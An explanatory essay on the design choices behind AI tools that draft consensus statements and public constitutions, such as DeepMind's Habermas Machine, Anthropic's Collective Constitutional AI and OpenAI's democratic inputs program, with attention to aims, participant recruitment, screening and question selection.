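# Design choices in AI tools that write consensus statements and public constitutions

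## What these tools do and who built them

A consensus tool uses software or AI to turn many people's opinions into a statement, or a set of statements, meant to have broad support. Some tools generate the statement from what participants have written. Others have participants vote on each other's sentences and select the ones that most people accept. Google DeepMind built tools that generate statements on political questions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, have used or funded related methods to ask the public how an AI model should behave.

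In an example from *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), three people in the UK each wrote a paragraph on whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving causes pollution and deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. From these paragraphs, a DeepMind model produced a joint statement that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The statement omits the second person's demand for lower limits but keeps their concern about pollution as a topic for education.

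### Why ask the public at all

A developer's staff currently decide how its chatbot should respond when a user asks for medical advice or an opinion on a politician. Anthropic directs Claude with a constitution, a written statement of principles for training an AI model, and its employees wrote the first version. In its 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledged the "outsized role" this gives developers. Anthropic also wrote the constitution it published in January 2026, though it sought feedback from outside experts. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

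Critics object to this arrangement, and the companies do too, in principle. The legal essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* finds that the 2026 constitution gives Anthropic the power to decide, and argues that such a thorough document makes open questions look settled. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) said more broadly that no single person, company or even country should dictate such decisions.

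*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight Institute, describes the weaknesses of older ways of consulting the public. Focus groups are too small to represent anyone but their members. Polls reach more people but collect only a few judgments from each person, allow no discussion and give different results when the wording changes. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people meet to discuss an issue, but this takes a lot of their time and doesn't scale to large numbers. Consultation can also be slow. A reform of the formula that allocates donor kidneys in the United States took 20 years.

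The essay connects these problems to the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma" of three democratic goals: political equality (every voice counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the matter through). A mass vote achieves equality and inclusion without deliberation. Open online forums let many people discuss, but organized groups can dominate them. A well-run assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but leaves nearly everyone else out.

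Consensus tools are meant to loosen this trade-off, since software can read thousands of opinions and a person can't. Another proposal comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), who argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. In the main cases below, by contrast, the developer either runs the process or pays for it.

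### Four terms from machine learning

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It produces sentences by repeating this prediction. Developers call a model at this stage "pretrained". It can continue almost any text, but it hasn't yet learned to answer questions helpfully, refuse dangerous requests or combine five opinions into one.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to such a task. Developers train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or reward some of its outputs over others, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs like the examples or the rewarded ones.

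A reward model is a second model that reads a piece of text and returns a number predicting how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, paid raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer fine-tunes the language model toward responses that score well. A personalized reward model also takes in one person's written opinion and predicts how much that person would like a given statement. DeepMind's tools rely on personalized reward models to score draft statements, instead of asking the participants, when there are more drafts than anyone would want to read.

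Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. For each prompt in a database, a grader model decides which of two possible responses better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These decisions become training data for a reward model, which guides the fine-tuning. Human raters can still contribute, as in the Anthropic experiment described below, where they supplied the data on helpfulness.

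Written principles matter for public input because people can read them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts a constitution, which the public can understand and debate, with the opaque choices of crowdworkers in RLHF. The Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organization that develops ways for the public to influence technology, explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that if sentences can steer a model, the public can help write them. But a principle that people can read can still have little effect on the model. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

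### From opinions to a model

Between a member of the public with an opinion and a model that behaves differently because of it, there are many steps. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the research paper that followed the blog post of the same name, drew them as a flowchart for their own experiment. A slightly longer sequence also covers the DeepMind and OpenAI work:

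1. The operator (the company, institute or research team that designs and runs the process) sets an aim. It may want a text that everyone can accept, a faithful picture of what people think, or a record of where they disagree.
2. The operator recruits participants and decides what to ask them.
3. Participants send in opinions or statements, and the operator decides which go forward.
4. People or models write the candidate texts, and people or models rank them.
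5. An aggregation rule, which is a formula for turning individual votes or rankings into a collective choice, determines the winners.
6. Staff or software rewrite the winners as principles for a model.
7. The developer uses the principles, or some of them, or none.
8. Someone tests the resulting text or model.

Few real processes include all eight. DeepMind's tools return a statement to the group whose opinions it was based on, and no developer trains a chatbot on it. In OpenAI's 2025 study, participants ranked ready-made chatbot responses and the company then derived rules from the rankings, so it had no statements from the public to admit or reject.

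### The main cases

DeepMind's first consensus tool was a 2022 prototype. Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK, sorted them into 746 small groups and asked each person to type an opinion on contested political questions, such as whether to tax unhealthy food or renationalize the railways. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, generated candidate statements. A reward model predicted how far each group member would agree with each candidate, and the system selected the one with the best predicted result for the group. Participants rated the selected statements and tended to prefer them to statements from language models without this training.

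The Habermas Machine is its successor. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Their experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, usually in groups of five that worked through three questions in about an hour. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but the team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample. Participants wrote their opinions in private and never talked to each other directly. The machine generated many candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them and ran a simulated election among them. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine used to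 generate revised versions for another vote. In a direct comparison, participants chose the machine's statements over those of human mediators more often than not.

Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) was a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 US adults to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. The participants used Polis, an open-source platform that lets people submit short statements and vote on each other's, and sorts them into opinion groups based on their votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the operators kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. The team turned the statements with the widest support into the Public constitution, a list of 75 principles. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the Public constitution, and the other used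 the Standard constitution, a list of 58 principles written by Anthropic. The blog post appeared in October 2023 and the paper in June 2024.

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. In May 2023 its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for prototypes of a "democratic process" for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by October 20 and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as when AI assistants may give medical, financial or legal advice, though teams could write their own. It said in advance that the results would not bind the company, at least for now, and that progress in the methods mattered more than the answers. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees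 and outside experts in democratic governance selected the ten teams. One team built a chatbot that drew out people's values and put them on cards for others to evaluate. Another let participants show how strongly they felt by spreading tokens over many statements, and a third developed a mathematical method for choosing a few positions that together cover a range of opinion.

At the end of the program, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to bring such input into its models. By February 2025 it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August it published a larger study, *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, drafted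 changes where the two differed, and adopted some of them after internal review.

A small circle of people built these projects. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a joint pilot in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI. The acknowledgments in OpenAI's grant announcement name Michiel Bakker of DeepMind and two of CCAI's leaders, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth. Similar choices in different projects are therefore weak evidence that the teams arrived at them independently.

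### When a choice is hidden

A choice is hidden when someone who reads only the result cannot see it, even if the operator explained it at length in an appendix. Most people who come across a consensus statement or a constitution will never open the appendix.

One principle in the Public constitution steers the model away from any response that promotes racism or sexism, "says racist or sexist things" or treats people worse because of their race or sexual preference. The CCAI team made it by combining three statements, according to Anthropic's blog post. One of the three, "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", appears in Huang and colleagues' paper as an example of a seed statement, which the operator enters before the public takes part. Participants could vote on it like any other statement, so the principle does have public support. But part of its wording came from the researchers,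 and nothing in the constitution shows this.

For the speed-limit statement, DeepMind's system generated 16 candidates and kept the one with the highest predicted average agreement. A rule that prioritized the least satisfied member might have selected a different text, perhaps one that gave more to the person who wanted lower limits. Readers can't tell from the statement which rule was used, or that there were 15 other drafts.

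Huang and colleagues argue that there is no independent measure of what the public wants, so nobody can check a tool's results against one. Nobody can directly observe "a public's preferences" for a model's behavior, and people disagree about what counts as a public or a preference. Every decision about how to collect and combine opinions therefore helps determine what the tool reports as the public's view.

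The CCAI team was unusually open about its judgment calls. It listed them in a blog post, from selecting participants to training the models, and noted that such decisions are "typically undisclosed or under-discussed". The team argued until launch over which platform to use, and abandoned a prototype of a rival to Polis at the last minute. It also wasn't sure it had made the right trade-off when removing duplicate statements. Much of the criticism that anyone can make of CCAI starts from this list, so readers should be cautious when comparing it with processes whose operators published less. DeepMind released its questions and data. OpenAI released its participants' responses and a list of limitations, but only outlined the internal review that decided which changes would enter the Model Spec.

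## Choosing the aim: agreement, representation or a record of disagreement

Before recruiting participants, an operator has to decide whether it wants agreement, an accurate picture of opinion or a record of disagreement. These aims can conflict, since a text that everyone accepts may reveal little about what they think. The choice is also hard to detect afterwards, because a consensus statement reads the same whether the group largely agreed from the start or the operator searched for something nobody would reject.

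Much of the later design follows from the aim. Tessler and colleagues built the Habermas Machine "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". They trained one model on participants' rankings to predict approval, and another on statements that participants had rated highly to write similar ones. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The same writing model with a different goal for this election might therefore produce quite different texts.

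### What the tools look for

The Habermas Machine writes statements intended to win approval within a small group, usually in the form "We believe...". The CCAI team favored sentences with support in every opinion group, so a large group couldn't get one adopted if a smaller group rejected it.

Tools like Polis rely on what *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the "bridging hypothesis", that a statement represents a public if people who are otherwise unlike each other endorse it. Polls rely on the "microcosm hypothesis", that a random sample has the same opinions as the whole population, within a margin of error. A poll can therefore succeed without finding agreement, for example by showing that 52% of a sample support a proposal and 48% oppose it. That proposal would probably fail a bridging test.

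In its 2025 study, OpenAI looked for gaps between its Model Spec and participants' rankings, so it wasn't seeking consensus in the same sense.

Some researchers want tools that show the range of views. Revel and Pénigaud describe "AI Reflectors", which would take people's considered opinions in their own words and return the areas of minimal consensus, the tensions that nobody can reconcile, and the reasons and emotions behind them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that first sorts contributions into a map of positions and then drafts a text. The text must cover the main positions, include at least one criticism from a minority and contain a "tension" line naming the value conflicts that remain. The system considers approval when choosing between drafts, but it marks a draft down for omitting an important criticism. Facilitators and participants'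 representatives would agree in advance on how much weight each goal could have. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, so there is no evidence yet on how groups would receive such texts.

### Five people and the voting age

DeepMind's researchers often illustrate their machine with the question "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Suppose five people answer it, and three say yes. One says that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, another that voting early builds a habit, and the third that young people will live longest with today's decisions. The other two people would keep the age at 18. One worries about the influence of parents and teachers, and the other thinks the vote should come with the other rights of adulthood. All five want schools to teach more about politics.

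The texts in this table are invented, but they show what each aim would tend to favor.

| Aim | Likely text |
|---|---|
| Highest approval from the group | "We believe that young people deserve a stronger voice in politics and that schools should prepare them to use it. Any change to the voting age should come with better political education." |
| Support in every opinion group | "Schools should teach all pupils how politics works." |
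| A picture of the range of views | "Three of us would lower the voting age, because 16-year-olds can pay tax, because early voting builds a habit, and because young people will live longest with the results. Two of us would keep it at 18, because of the influence of parents and teachers and because voting belongs with adulthood." |
| A record of disagreement | "We agree that schools should teach more about politics. We disagree on the voting age, mainly about whether a vote should follow from paying tax or from becoming an adult." |

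The approval-seeking text includes something for everyone but doesn't answer the question. It may not win, however. If all three supporters ranked a draft plainly calling for a voting age of 16 above every other draft, a majority count would select it, and its "we" would include the two opponents who reject that view. The outcome depends on the aggregation rule and on what people write in the round of criticism.

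If the operator keeps only what both camps accept, the result leaves out the voting age, because three people support the change and two don't. Someone who reads only the result would never know that the subject had come up.

The description of the range of views is the most complete, but it contains no proposal. The record of disagreement is more useful for planning the next discussion, but someone has to decide what the disagreement is really about before writing it. The person who worried about parents and teachers could fairly complain that this version omits that worry.

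### The case against agreement as the goal

The political theorist Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that DeepMind's design requires agreement, although democratic deliberation doesn't. A session can't end with the members concluding that their positions are irreconcilable, and if they reach no agreement, the machine has failed. He thinks a discussion without agreement can still succeed by improving people's arguments and making the eventual decision more legitimate. He also thinks that any outcome should remain open to challenge, and that the machine instead presents its statement as final.

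Part of this dispute is about the machine's name. Palomo Hernández argues that the developers' reason for choosing it confuses a condition of honest argument with its goal. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement, since anyone who isn't is only trying to impose a position. That doesn't mean they should end up agreeing, and Palomo Hernández notes that Habermas called consensus "unattainable".

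Habermas's own late work fits this reading. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) describes people discussing the relevant topics, information and proposals, with arguments for and against, before deciding by majority vote. He expected public debate to produce several competing public opinions. In societies without a shared religion or worldview, he thought citizens could reach political compromises because they already accept the same constitution.

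Habermas himself also objected to the project. The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) summarizes an article in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in which he said the researchers had misunderstood his theory and his name was apparently being used for promotion. He hadn't approved its use. DeepMind replied that it didn't intend to use his name for any future project or service.

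Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but he doubts whether a consensus generator produces the right kind of agreement. He also raises questions about its moral inclusivity and the idea of rationality built into it.

The tool can still be useful even if it rests on a mistake about Habermas. A committee that has to send a joint letter, for example, needs a text its members can sign. The criticism matters more when an operator presents such a text as the outcome of democratic deliberation, or as what the public thinks.

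The machine's developers describe their aim more broadly in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. The paper was first presented in April 2025, before Palomo Hernández's article appeared, so it isn't a direct reply to him. By "common ground" they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but don't necessarily hold as deep beliefs. These could include a list of shared values, or a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later negotiation or vote. People might even accept an outcome they disagree with because they found the process fair.

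A machine of this kind can record disagreement. All five people in the voting-age group could endorse an accurate account of their split, and they might well prefer it to a vague compromise. But the machine would return that account only if its writing model happened to produce one and its reward model predicted that people would like it. Maximizing approval doesn't require a statement to mention any dispute. The developers found the machine's statements informative in groups of up to five, but they warn that optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups could lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

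Some of the criticism would apply to any vote. A referendum on the voting age also settles the matter, at least for a while, and the losing side has to live with the result. But a referendum comes with a tally, and anyone who sees 52% to 48% knows that nearly half the voters disagreed. A consensus statement has no such number unless the operator adds one, so the complaint about forced agreement applies to consensus tools in particular. It is also relevant to CCAI, whose Public constitution leaves out the statements that divided the participants.

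### Private opinions and open discussion

Palomo Hernández also objects that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote and ranked alone, and never had to answer another person's argument. Some changed their minds, but he attributes this to a text an algorithm had selected for its acceptability, not to an exchange of reasons. He compares the design to the division of labor in automated work, with people reduced to supplying opinions and scoring drafts while the software does the rest.

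Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, raises a similar objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who develop a policy by interacting only with the machine. They avoid the friction of a real argument, which he thinks is how people come to understand each other's values. He also objects that DeepMind measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Without knowing that, it's hard to tell whether a group has dealt with its differences or merely found wording that covers them.

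DeepMind's researchers see advantages in keeping participants apart, which they call "caucus mediation". People may be more honest when the rest of the group can't judge them, and nobody has to put their name to an unpopular opinion. In a room with three confident supporters of votes at 16, for example, one of the two opponents might keep quiet. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints.

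The survey answers partly address Sætra's concern about understanding, although they rely on people judging their own learning. They don't settle the question of trust. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the developers cite Sætra and accept that digital methods may struggle to build trust, empathy and reciprocity. They don't know whether a group needs these to write a good proposal or to stand by it later. They note that a policy everyone supports in principle could still fail if the people involved don't trust each other.

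How serious the objection is depends on what the tools are compared with. Voters also make their final choice alone, "in the isolation of the voting booth", as Habermas puts it. Poll respondents usually just pick from a list, whereas each participant in DeepMind's experiments wrote two pieces of text and could get the group's statement changed. Polis users read each other's sentences but respond by voting on them. Reber's *AI and Deliberation* finds that new AI tools for democracy resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation, and it calls the Habermas Machine "misnamed". Palomo Hernández concedes that many of his criticisms also apply to other organized forms of deliberation, but he believes AI often makes the problems worse.

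Still, voters can argue in public for months before an election, and members of a citizens' assembly argue face to face. Participants in DeepMind's experiments had no comparable discussion during the process, so the objection holds as a criticism of this protocol.

The criticism doesn't apply to all AI mediation. The developers mention research on Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, where people talk by video and software manages the discussion. Participants rated these sessions about as highly as ones with human moderators on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. An operator can therefore automate moderation and still let people talk to each other. This is harder to scale than collecting written statements, because a thousand people can't all hold one conversation.

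### The company behind the tool and the process around it

Palomo Hernández suggests that Google's research on deliberative democracy works as marketing. If people see AI helping citizens to agree, they may worry less about its risks and demand less regulation, which would suit a company that sells AI. He infers this from Google's interests and offers no direct evidence about DeepMind's motives. He relied on published material because the machine had run only in DeepMind's own experiments.

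Palomo Hernández also makes an argument that doesn't depend on motives. In ordinary politics, organizations such as parties and trade unions connect small discussions to the wider public, but the machine leaves them out and collects opinions from separate individuals. Its designers also decided that a good process should be efficient, fair and scalable. He doesn't object to saving time or money as such, but he thinks DeepMind did so by cutting out important parts of deliberation.

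Participants can easily overlook such decisions because the statements seem neutral. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. Sætra worries that people who trust a machine to be neutral will examine its statements less critically. A statement can treat both sides of the voting-age debate fairly and still reflect the designers' decision that the group should converge.

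These concerns mostly don't depend on whether a tool seeks agreement. If Google built a tool for mapping disagreement, critics could ask the same questions about the company's motives and its control over the design. They could also ask them about Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a direct interest in the rules for their own models. The complaint that parties and unions are missing applies equally to polls and to most citizens' assemblies, which also recruit individuals.

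The developers answer that the machine should be one part of a larger process. They intend its statements as proposals for people to criticize, revise, and approve or reject, not as binding policy. They suggest using it in deliberative polls, on school boards, in university governance and for drafting a party's platform. Drafting a platform would put the machine inside the kind of organization that Palomo Hernández says it bypasses. The developers leave open who should train and run it.

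This is a reasonable answer, but its value depends on the surrounding process. Participants in the 2024 experiments had no body, such as a school board or party, to take their statement to, so the results can't show whether one would treat it as a draft for debate or as an excuse to stop debating.

### Is there a collective will to find?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will is indeterminate. People's preferences depend partly on the context in which they are asked, and no collective preference exists independently of the procedure that represents it. This challenges an assumption that people on both sides of this debate might make, that a public has a single will which a good enough tool could discover. A poll, a vote or an AI summary can offer at most a "reasonable representation", which responds to real changes in what people want and helps them interpret their situation,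 but can be wrong.

They compare a good representation to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing a route. They support using AI tools to help people discover common ground and reflect on their own views, but warn against using the results to make binding decisions or to justify political decisions already made.

On this account, none of the four voting-age texts is the group's true opinion, and the best choice depends on what the group needs a text for. A record of disagreement would help it plan another meeting. If it had to send a recommendation to Parliament tomorrow, a compromise might be more useful, preferably with the 3–2 split reported alongside it.

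A constitution for an AI model is a harder case, because the developer needs the text to guide behavior. A line recording that the public is divided gives the grader model in Constitutional AI no basis for choosing between two responses, unless someone first turns it into an instruction, such as to present both sides. A principle that everyone accepts needs less work, so developers have a practical reason to prefer agreement. But the questions that divide the public most are then the most likely to be left out of the constitution. The model will still respond when users ask about them, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

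## Choosing who takes part and what they are asked

Whether a group can agree depends partly on who is in it and what the operator asks them. The operator chooses both before anyone writes or votes on a statement.

### Defining the public

According to Huang and colleagues' blog post, the CCAI team considered finding participants through social media advertisements, op-eds or its own contacts. It also considered starting with groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning and letting their members bring in others. That would have given more say to minorities within the field, but also to people who already work on AI. The team settled on a sample of US adults as a manageable first step. It chose the United States partly because several team members lived there and knew it well.

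PureSpectrum, a survey company, supplied the 1,002 participants. The team relied on the company's demographic tools, so it balanced the sample on age, gender, income and geography but not on race, which the tools didn't cover. The participants voted on statements about racism and the needs of marginalized communities, though nobody had checked whether the group's racial makeup matched the country's. Huang and colleagues call the sample "representative" in their paper. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) more accurately describes the aim as a "roughly representative" sample.

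A balanced sample matches the population on the traits the operator chose, but can differ widely from it on others. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a project that combined public and expert input, recruited participants through the online platform Prolific to match US adults on gender, age and political party. The sample came close on all three. But only 31% of participants were Protestant, against 46% of the public, and 1% had left education by the end of middle school, against 10%. Participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public.

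DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine on a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) of 2,110 UK users of a crowdsourcing site, where people do small online tasks for pay. Their self-reported demographics were reasonably close to the UK population's, except that too few were over 65. For the virtual citizens' assembly, DeepMind had the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit experienced in running such assemblies, recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region.

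Tessler and colleagues found that the assembly endorsed the machine's statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had. They also reweighted some of the crowdsourced data to correct for demographic imbalance and got similar results. This is decent evidence that the average result doesn't depend on the kind of people who use crowdsourcing sites. It is much weaker evidence about any one group, since 200 people matched to the population would include only a few dozen over 65. The developers accept in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* that they still need to test subgroups separately. The machine's predictions could also be less accurate for people unlike those in its training sample.

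### Two questions that decided who could vote

CCAI had another condition for entry. PureSpectrum's respondents first had to answer two multiple-choice questions:

- "What topics have you discussed with your friends/family in the last month?" The choices were the economy, generative AI or ChatGPT, TikTok, the 2024 elections, and none of these.
- "What news articles have you read in the last 4 months?" Here the choices were generative AI or ChatGPT, food, the US economy, social media, music, and none of these.

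The team invited only people who chose the AI answer to both questions. This rule is in the appendix, while the main text describes a looser test of having read about generative AI *or* discussed it.

The team added the screen because participants in its pilots were confused and submitted off-topic statements without it. The blog post quotes one unclear statement that begins "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". The team had tried other ways of educating participants about the subject, but the data were still poor.

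There is a reasonable case for such a screen, since someone who has never heard of a chatbot may have no view on how one should behave, and random votes add only noise. But the two questions measured interest in AI, not the ability to give a sensible answer. The quoted submission could have come from someone who didn't know what generative AI was or wasn't paying attention. And a person who never talks about AI may still use it, or may avoid it out of distrust.

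Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen wouldn't bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But to pass, people had to have both discussed generative AI in the past month and read about it in the past four months, so the share who would pass was probably well below 58%. The team's descriptions of the screen don't give the pass rate or make clear whether people could tick more than one answer. If they couldn't, anyone who had read about both food and AI might have failed by choosing food.

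Bakker and colleagues dealt with bad data differently in DeepMind's 2022 prototype. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of people whose two answers often differed widely. This filter was also strict, keeping only about two thirds of participants. It may have removed some people who were unsure, but it didn't select for interest in the topic.

One of OpenAI's grant teams taught people about the issue instead. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes sessions in which participants first learned about a question, such as how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice, then wrote answers and voted on each other's. Developing one policy this way took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, so teaching at this scale is affordable. It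 might not have worked for CCAI, whose own attempts at education had failed in the pilots, but Huang and colleagues recommend more extensive teaching for future projects in communities with little experience of generative AI.

### How a screen can change the result

Suppose 40% of the public would pass a screening test, and 80% of these people agree with some statement about AI. Among the 60% who would fail, 50% agree. If the operator collects votes only from people who pass, it will report 80% support, but support among the whole public is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

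The error equals the share of people excluded times the difference between the two groups, here 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points. If the screen admitted 58% of the public instead, the same difference of opinion would still produce an error of about 13 points. These invented figures show that the error can also go the other way or vanish.

| Support among the 40% admitted | Support among the 60% excluded | Support in the whole public | Error in the reported figure |
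|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 18 points too high |
| 50% | 80% | 68% | 18 points too low |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | None |

Balancing the sample on age or income wouldn't necessarily correct an over-representation of people who talk and read about AI. The operator could recruit the right number of older people on low incomes, for example, and still get only those who follow the subject.

Nobody can tell from CCAI's published votes whether the screen had such an effect, because everyone who voted had passed it. A researcher could find out how many people fail and how they would vote by recruiting a new sample through the same company, asking the two screening questions and then admitting everyone. Participants would get a short explanation of chatbots and an attention check, and would vote on the same statements. If the people who failed the screen agreed with each statement about as often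 as those who passed, the screen did little harm. Opinions have probably moved since 2023, so the researcher would need to compare the two groups within the new sample rather than compare new votes with old ones.

Breaking down the existing votes by age or income would help a little by showing whether opinions varied much among the people admitted. The team chose not to do this, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups, but acknowledged that such an analysis could help show whether marginalized people had a fair say.

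The screen probably made little difference to principles such as being honest or respectful, which few people would reject whether or not they keep up with AI. It is more likely to have affected statements about how much people should rely on a chatbot or what the chatbot should be allowed to do.

### Optimists online and people offline

The grant teams' experience suggests that interest in AI affects people's answers. In its 2024 summary of the program, OpenAI reports that some teams found their online recruits leaned optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. An operator that recruits online could therefore overestimate how happy the public is with its chatbot, even if it balances its sample carefully.

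The use of AI may also put some people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel in Germany about their interest in deliberation run by humans or by AI. Respondents were less interested in the AI version. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty" and warn of a new "deliberative divide". The respondents already answer surveys online, so people who don't might be even more reluctant.

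Another grant team, Inclusive.AI, worked with people with disabilities in the United States and people in the Global South, and used a chatbot to moderate their discussions. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) note that satisfaction differed between participants who had trusted AI beforehand and those who hadn't. They suggest that skeptics may need a human moderator. Otherwise, a consensus tool that requires people to deal with an AI system could lose the participants who object to AI systems most strongly.

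Most of the teams had serious difficulty reaching people with little access to digital technology, whom the usual recruitment platforms don't cover. Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, held discussions both online and in person, but speech-recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. If software summarizes a discussion from a bad transcript, the summary will miss some of what those speakers said. The Ubuntu-AI team tried to encourage participation with a platform that pays African artists and designers when they contribute their work to machine learning.

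All this assumes that the sample should ideally mirror the whole population. Moats and Ganguly list this among the assumptions that OpenAI's program took for granted. However, OpenAI suggested in a footnote to its original call for proposals that questions about a minority might need more participants from that minority, and that questions about children might need teachers and psychologists. A balanced sample of 1,000 would contain very few blind people, for instance, and the rest could easily outvote them on how a chatbot should describe an image. An operator who wants to know what most people think should keep the sample balanced, but one who wants a good rule for describing images should probably recruit more blind people and disclose having done so.

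### Who writes the questions

A language model drafted the questions for DeepMind's experiments. Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 examples for the 2022 prototype, mostly of the form "Should we...?", and showed Chinchilla ten at a time, chosen at random, so that it would produce another. They repeated this until they had 3,500 new questions, then read them all and kept 2,922. They removed questions that were nonsense, used technical jargon, were for other countries to decide, or were too broad or too narrow for reasonable disagreement. They also removed ones they thought might provoke extremist or discriminatory views, particularly about groups protected by law. The Habermas Machine's set of roughly 5,500 questions came from a similar process, which also included vetting to reduce the risk of offensive comments.

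The vetting is easy to defend, since the researchers were putting strangers into groups and passing their opinions through a machine. But it means the machine was tested on questions its makers considered fairly safe, so the results don't show how well it would handle a dispute that a real council or parliament couldn't avoid.

Some of the remaining questions were contentious. The citizens' assembly discussed nine questions on topics that people in the training sessions had rated as highly important, including immigration, Brexit and the prison population. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that opinions across the assembly moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine, but opinions on Brexit didn't move at all. If all nine questions had been like the Brexit one, the assembly might have looked much less open to persuasion, so the choice of topics affects what such an experiment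 appears to show.

OpenAI gave its grant teams a list of eight policy questions on subjects such as emotional support, personalization and how to depict "a CEO" in a generated image. It encouraged questions that needed more than a yes or no, whereas most of DeepMind's were yes-or-no questions. Konya and colleagues took the subject of medical advice from the list and added two of their own: vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

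The firmer limit was that every question had to concern model behavior. OpenAI said this would let it test modified versions of a model against each other, and acknowledged that the public could also have a say on matters such as AI's economic impact and who should share in the benefits. Participants could discuss when ChatGPT should comfort a lonely user, but not whether the company should make money from lonely users. Moats and Ganguly describe the same problem in British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, which required particular kinds of evidence and so sidelined activists whose objections were about economics rather than safety.

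They also think the call shaped the teams' methods. Nearly all ten projects were variations on Polis, and the call included a sketch of a similar system. This is plausible, but OpenAI and its advisers also chose which teams to fund, and that selection may explain the similarity just as well.

CCAI gave its participants more freedom. The web page invited them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and asked for general statements beginning "The AI should...". It didn't show them examples of how a model behaves. Huang and colleagues later wrote that such examples could have helped people connect an abstract principle to its effects, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it. For example, two participants might both vote for "The AI should be law abiding" but disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how to pick locks.

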